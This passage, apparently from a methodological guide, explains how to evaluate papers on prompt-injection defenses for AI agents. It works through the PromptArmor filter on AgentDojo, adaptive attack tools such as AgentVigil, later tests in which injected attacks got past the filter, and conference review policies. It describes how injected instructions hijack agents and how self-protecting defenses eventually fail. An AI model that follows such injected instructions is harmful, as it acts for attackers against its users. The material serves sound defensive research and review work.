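| See who designed the attacks, and when | Someone with a reason to succeed attacked the finished defense | The low rate may come from a weak attacker |

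A paper can pass all six checks and still describe a defense that doesn't work, because the checks only compare its claims with the evidence its authors chose to report. Failing a check seldom justifies rejecting the paper, since the authors can usually fix the problem by narrowing the claim.

A missing threat model is the most damaging flaw. In a position paper on correcting the scientific record, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) quote Carlini's objection to InstaHide, a method for training models on private data. Its designers called it private "without ever saying what that means", so no attack could count as breaking it.

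If a paper uses the word "provably", the reader has to check each step from the theorem to the deployed system. Sometimes the problem is in the theorem itself. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper on private training data that won an award in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Critics found that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion, which a careful reader could have noticed without running any experiments.

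Listing what the authors did not test also helps a reader judge their wording. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) builds this step into a system of AI agents that writes papers. If a study tested only logistic regression, the list contains "linear classifiers", and the system rejects sentences that state a finding about that whole class. With the list, the system's automatic auditor caught four of five overreaching sentences that human readers had found, compared with three without it. The test was tiny, and the five sentences came from the papers that had prompted the change. For a defense paper, the list would usually include other underlying models, other benchmarks and attackers who have read the paper.

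### A worked reading of PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) is a good paper to practice on because its headline figure is zero. It presents a filter that asks a language model to find and delete injected instructions, tested on AgentDojo with an agent running GPT-4.1. The table shows the main results for four screening models. A miss is a contaminated tool result that the filter lets through.

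| Screening model | False positives | Misses | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |

A reader can check how much a paper's claims depend on the name of its defense by replacing the name with an arbitrary label. If "G0034" replaces "PromptArmor", the abstract loses almost nothing. It still states that G0034 has false positive and miss rates below 1% on AgentDojo with three named models, and that the attack success rate falls below 1%. The table supports these claims, and they don't depend on the word "armor".

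Shi and colleagues specify only part of their threat model. They say what the attacker wants (to make the agent do the attacker's task) and controls (some of the data the agent reads), but not what the attacker knows about the filter or how many attempts the attacker gets. A reader can tell that the claim covers a poisoned web page, but not whether it covers an attacker who has read the filter's prompt.

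PromptArmor's conclusion is worded less carefully than its abstract. It calls the defense "effective across a variety of settings", but every test used AgentDojo, and GPT-4.1 is the only agent model the paper names. It also says the defense "remains robust against strong adaptive attacks specifically crafted to evade it", but that claim depends on a single experiment.

In the body of their paper, Shi and colleagues list computational efficiency as an advantage. They give no running times or prices, although the filter sends everything the agent reads to a second model. As evidence, they say that the method needs no training and that smaller models can do the screening. An open model with 32 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4.1, which supports the claim about smaller models, but the smallest model tested flagged 63% of clean inputs in one mode and missed 76% of attacks in the other.

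*Utility and false positives.* They report both error rates and the share of tasks completed under attack, which is more than many defense papers include. They don't report the share completed with no attack, which is the normal situation for most users. The false positive rate is only a partial substitute, because a false alarm may not spoil the task. At 0.56% per tool result, an agent that reads ten results has about a 5.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

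*Attempts and scenarios.* The main test uses 629 scenarios and four of AgentDojo's built-in attacks. Shi and colleagues count a scenario as breached if any of the four works, which is stricter than averaging them. The upper limit of almost 0.5% calculated for Aegis applies if the scenarios are independent, but AgentDojo builds them from only 27 attacker goals. Counting each goal as one observation raises the limit to about 10%. Shi and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

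A reader can also find a discrepancy in the o4-mini row with simple arithmetic. The reported rate is 0.08%, but under the paper's counting rule the smallest possible nonzero rate is one breach in 629 scenarios, or 0.16%. The reported figure would fit two successes among the 2,516 separate runs, so it may be an average over the four attacks. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

The four fixed attacks in PromptArmor's test come from AgentDojo, whose designers wrote them before PromptArmor existed, so this part of the test is static. For the adaptive part, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, an automated tool that revises its attacks according to how often they succeed. Five of AgentVigil's nine authors also worked on PromptArmor. AgentVigil's attacks, developed against the defended agent, succeeded in 0.34% of cases with PromptArmor and 36.99% without it.

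That result is less clearly a success when compared with the other run in the same table. Attacks that the tool developed against an undefended agent succeeded against that agent in 70.48% of cases, so the attacks it adapted to PromptArmor were about half as effective to begin with. The tool learns from its successes, so the low rate may mean that too few early attempts succeeded for it to improve its attacks. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the tool made. "Resisted one automated adaptive attack" would be accurate, but "robust against strong adaptive attacks" is an overclaim.

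The paper also does several things well that the six checks don't cover. It includes the poor results with GPT-3.5 and small models. It compares PromptArmor with MELON and DataSentinel, earlier defenses by some of the same researchers, and reports that both did worse. Shi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 had memorized AgentDojo and found close matches for only 3.5% of the samples.

The narrowest claim this evidence supports is roughly: "On AgentDojo's 629 scenarios, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and filter, PromptArmor lowered the success rate of four built-in attacks from 54.5% to 0.0% and raised task completion under attack from 64% to 72%. It flagged 0.56% of clean tool results. Attacks from one automated adaptive tool succeeded in 0.3% of cases. We did not measure cost, task completion without attacks, or resistance to an attacker who knows the filter's prompt."

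Later tests are consistent with that claim but give less support to the conclusion's wording. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' harder test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 75.5% of attacks got past PromptArmor. Geng and colleagues tested it on questions about research papers. One fixed attack succeeded in 25% of cases with the filter and 28% without it, another succeeded in 10% either way, and an adaptive attack succeeded in 75% with the filter and 99% without it. They also found that defenses in general work poorly when the attacker's task resembles the user's, which removes one of the cues PromptArmor uses.

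*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), which presents a rival defense, reports attack success rates with PromptArmor for two agents. Depending on the kind of attack, the rates were 1.6% to 4.0% for an agent running GPT-4o and 1.7% to 58.5% for one running the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. If the same model did the screening for both agents, part of the good result with GPT-4o came from the agent's own resistance to injections that the filter missed.

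*The Devil is in the Context* reports the most favorable later result for PromptArmor. New attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with PromptArmor and 17.5% with no defense, and the agent kept a utility of 90%. Every rate in that experiment is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 cases. If so, three attacks succeeded with PromptArmor and seven with no defense, a difference that could easily be chance.

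### Checks that need the code

If a paper's code is public, a reviewer can run a trivial defense through the same test. The crudest is a detector that flags everything, so its attack success rate is always 0%, as *Semantic Overlays* (2026) points out. A fairer baseline is an ordinary language model prompted to delete anything that looks like an instruction. Shi and colleagues recommend PromptArmor itself as a baseline, which is suitable because it is only a prompt around an existing model.

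If the new method clearly beats the trivial one, its extra components help on that benchmark. If the two tie, either the extra components don't help or the benchmark is too easy to show the difference, and finding out which requires a harder test.

The reviewer can also switch the defense off and run the same attacks against the same version of the model, recording whether each refusal came from the defense or the model. The study of guardrails that separated a filter's blocks from the model's own refusals shows why this record matters. In *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks from an existing benchmark failed against every configuration, including the one with no defense, because the underlying model was recent.

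*AutoDojo* reports a comparison that has both this problem and a loss of utility. The standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding the classifier PIGuard lowered that rate to 0.0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell by over a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place, so the user would have gained very little for the lost utility.

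A paper passes this check if attacks succeed much less often against the defended agent than against the undefended one, because the defense then deserves the credit. If the gap is small, the low success rate is mostly due to the model. Readers can't make this comparison unless the paper names the model, and *Semantic Overlays* notes that the paper on a defense called WARD reports attack success of 1% to 6% without naming one. Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In results from Geng and colleagues that *Semantic Overlays* quotes, the same simple attack succeeded in 92% of cases against GPT-4o and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

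Checking the scoring rule takes longer but needs no computing. A reviewer can find the lines that decide whether an attack succeeded, then read about twenty runs scored as successes and twenty scored as failures. If a user would have sorted them the same way, the rate measures roughly what its name suggests. If the scoring program counts a quoted hotel review as a breach, or misses an attack that reached its goal by an unexpected route, the reported rate is wrong by an unknown amount, and the authors need to rescore the runs before anyone interprets it.

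### An informed attacker

The check that takes the most work is to have someone outside the team attack the finished defense with full knowledge of its design. Before starting, the tester and the authors should agree on what the attacker can see, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as success. Otherwise either side can dispute the result.

A successful attack within those terms refutes the claim, but a failed attack is informative only if the attacker was capable. To check this, the tester should run the same attacker against the undefended agent and other defenses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a convincing pass. The researchers built an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, and they ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of a model guarding secrets. Every defense that relied on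 the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The result of zero leaks is believable because the attacker broke other defenses. The 15,000 attempts were not independent, since each round built on earlier ones, so the usual calculation would overstate how much they rule out. The result also covers only secrets leaked through the model's replies, not, for example, an agent sending money to the wrong account.

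Such tests are getting easier to run. Geng and colleagues' platform, PIArena, puts attacks and defenses behind a common interface and includes an adaptive attack that needs no access to a model's internals. A reviewer could run it in far less time than it takes to write a new attack. But an attack that every author can run in advance will gradually become another fixed benchmark, so it can't fully replace an attack written by someone who has read the paper.

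### What conferences can require

Reviewers have a few weeks and many papers, so what they check depends partly on what the conference asks for. Rangarajan and Krishnan propose seven standards for NeurIPS to pilot in 2027:

- at most two new acronyms per abstract, with a one-line statement of what any system named by an acronym does;
- a readability threshold, which starts as a warning;
- three declared core citations, and a specific claim for every other citation to support;
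- a figure that explains the main contribution on its own;
- a 100-word plain language summary that avoids the paper's own acronyms;
- a machine-readable glossary of acronyms;
- open software that measures all of this at submission.

The one-line statement and the plain summary would help with suggestive names, because authors would have to say what the method does. None of the seven standards requires checking a claim against its evidence. "Aegis provably eliminates prompt injection" is short and readable and contains no acronym, so it would pass. Rangarajan and Krishnan set a measurable goal for each standard, such as a 30% fall in new acronyms per abstract, and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the standards work.

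Oh wants reviewer guidelines to include a check that a paper's wording matches its reported statistics. Authors would write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown. Oh also discourages reviewers from routinely asking for more baselines, since such requests push authors to chase narrow leads. These changes require no new experiments, but an author who adopts them alone may lose out to competitors who make bolder claims, so Oh wants conferences to impose them on everyone.

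In artifact evaluation, a separate committee tries to run a paper's code and sometimes to reproduce its main results, usually after the paper has been accepted. This can expose missing components and broken scripts. Judging by the audit of nearly 750 papers described earlier, many would fail. A pass means that the numbers are repeatable, but a paper that tests its defense against a weak attack and reports a 0% attack success rate will still pass, because the committee will get 0% too.

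Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences should concentrate on correcting papers after publication, because finding a deep flaw usually takes longer than the review period. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the major machine learning conferences. Its reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Critics often post corrections on blogs and social media, where few people see them. One published critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes.

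Critiques can be wrong too, and Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from research on defenses. Critics of a method for robust image classification first reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. The track Schaeffer and colleagues propose would accept reproducibility studies but give most credit to papers that overturn widely held beliefs, so failed attacks on a defense would probably still be hard to publish.

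STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone furthest in testing authors directly. Each submission to its 2027 meeting needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may appear on more than five. The organizers describe all these rules as experiments.

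STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, although reviewers don't have to watch the video and the paper is supposed to remain the main object of review. A video could help with a defense paper built on its own formalism, because an author who has to explain the theorem aloud will find it harder to skip the assumption it most depends on. A video wouldn't stop a team that understands its method from overstating what the method achieves.

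### Whether checklists change papers

The best evidence on whether reporting checklists work comes from medicine and is mixed. Oh presents CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, as a model that improved practice, but gives no figures. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Careful authors may also prefer those journals, which could explain some of the difference.

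A randomized trial run at the journal PLOS ONE (Hair et al., 2019) avoids that problem. It covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research and required a random half of the authors to complete a reporting checklist. No paper in either group complied with the whole checklist. Only the item on how the animals were kept clearly improved, from 52% of papers to 74%.

Enforcing a checklist or style guide may matter more than its form. Rangarajan and Krishnan cite research in which medical journals that enforce a style guide had steadier or improving readability. That comparison is observational, and readable papers can still overclaim. NeurIPS already uses a checklist to tell authors to match their claims to their results, but promotional words have continued to become more common in its abstracts, with no sign that the checklist restrained them.

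No study has tested whether a checklist reduces overclaims in defense papers. A conference could test this by giving the six text checks to a random half of its reviewers. Other readers, who don't know which papers were reviewed with the checks, would then compare each paper's final claims with its evidence.

### Costs and underclaiming

Every requirement takes time. STOC received 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours. Limits on submissions save reviewing time but can shut people out. ICLR allows 20 papers per author for 2027 but only one for "new authors", meaning people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighboring field. That definition includes security researchers who have published for years, but only at security conferences.

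Such rules can also burden particular groups. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow worries that videos will disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit will hurt students whose advisor is on many papers. Requiring every defense paper to include an outside attack would favor companies that can pay for one. Even Jia and colleagues had to keep their samples small because of the computing involved.

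Reviewers can avoid much of this by letting authors either add evidence or narrow the claim. A student with one graphics card can't commission an attack from someone who knows how the defense works, but can write "we tested only fixed attacks". This works only if reviewers then accept the paper with the narrower claim. The interviews with security reviewers suggest that some would not, since they brought up novelty far more often than support for claims.

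Pressure to be modest can lead researchers to claim too little. *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), by the language researcher Samuel Bowman, warns against underclaiming, or understating what current systems can do. Bowman found that researchers who wanted to resist hype often cited failures of old models as if they applied to the latest ones. He argued that this also misleads readers and leaves society less prepared for the harm that capable systems could do.

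Critics of defenses can easily overclaim too. AgentDojo's original attack success rates describe models from 2024, so they are poor evidence about agents in use today. Someone who concludes from the re-tests of in-band defenses that nothing works may leave out a filter that would have stopped most casual attackers. Critics should therefore report the same details as designers: the model, the number of attempts and the success rate with the defense switched off. PromptArmor let through 75.5% of attacks in one later test and 7.5% in another, so quoting only the 75.5% would be as selective as quoting only the 0% result.
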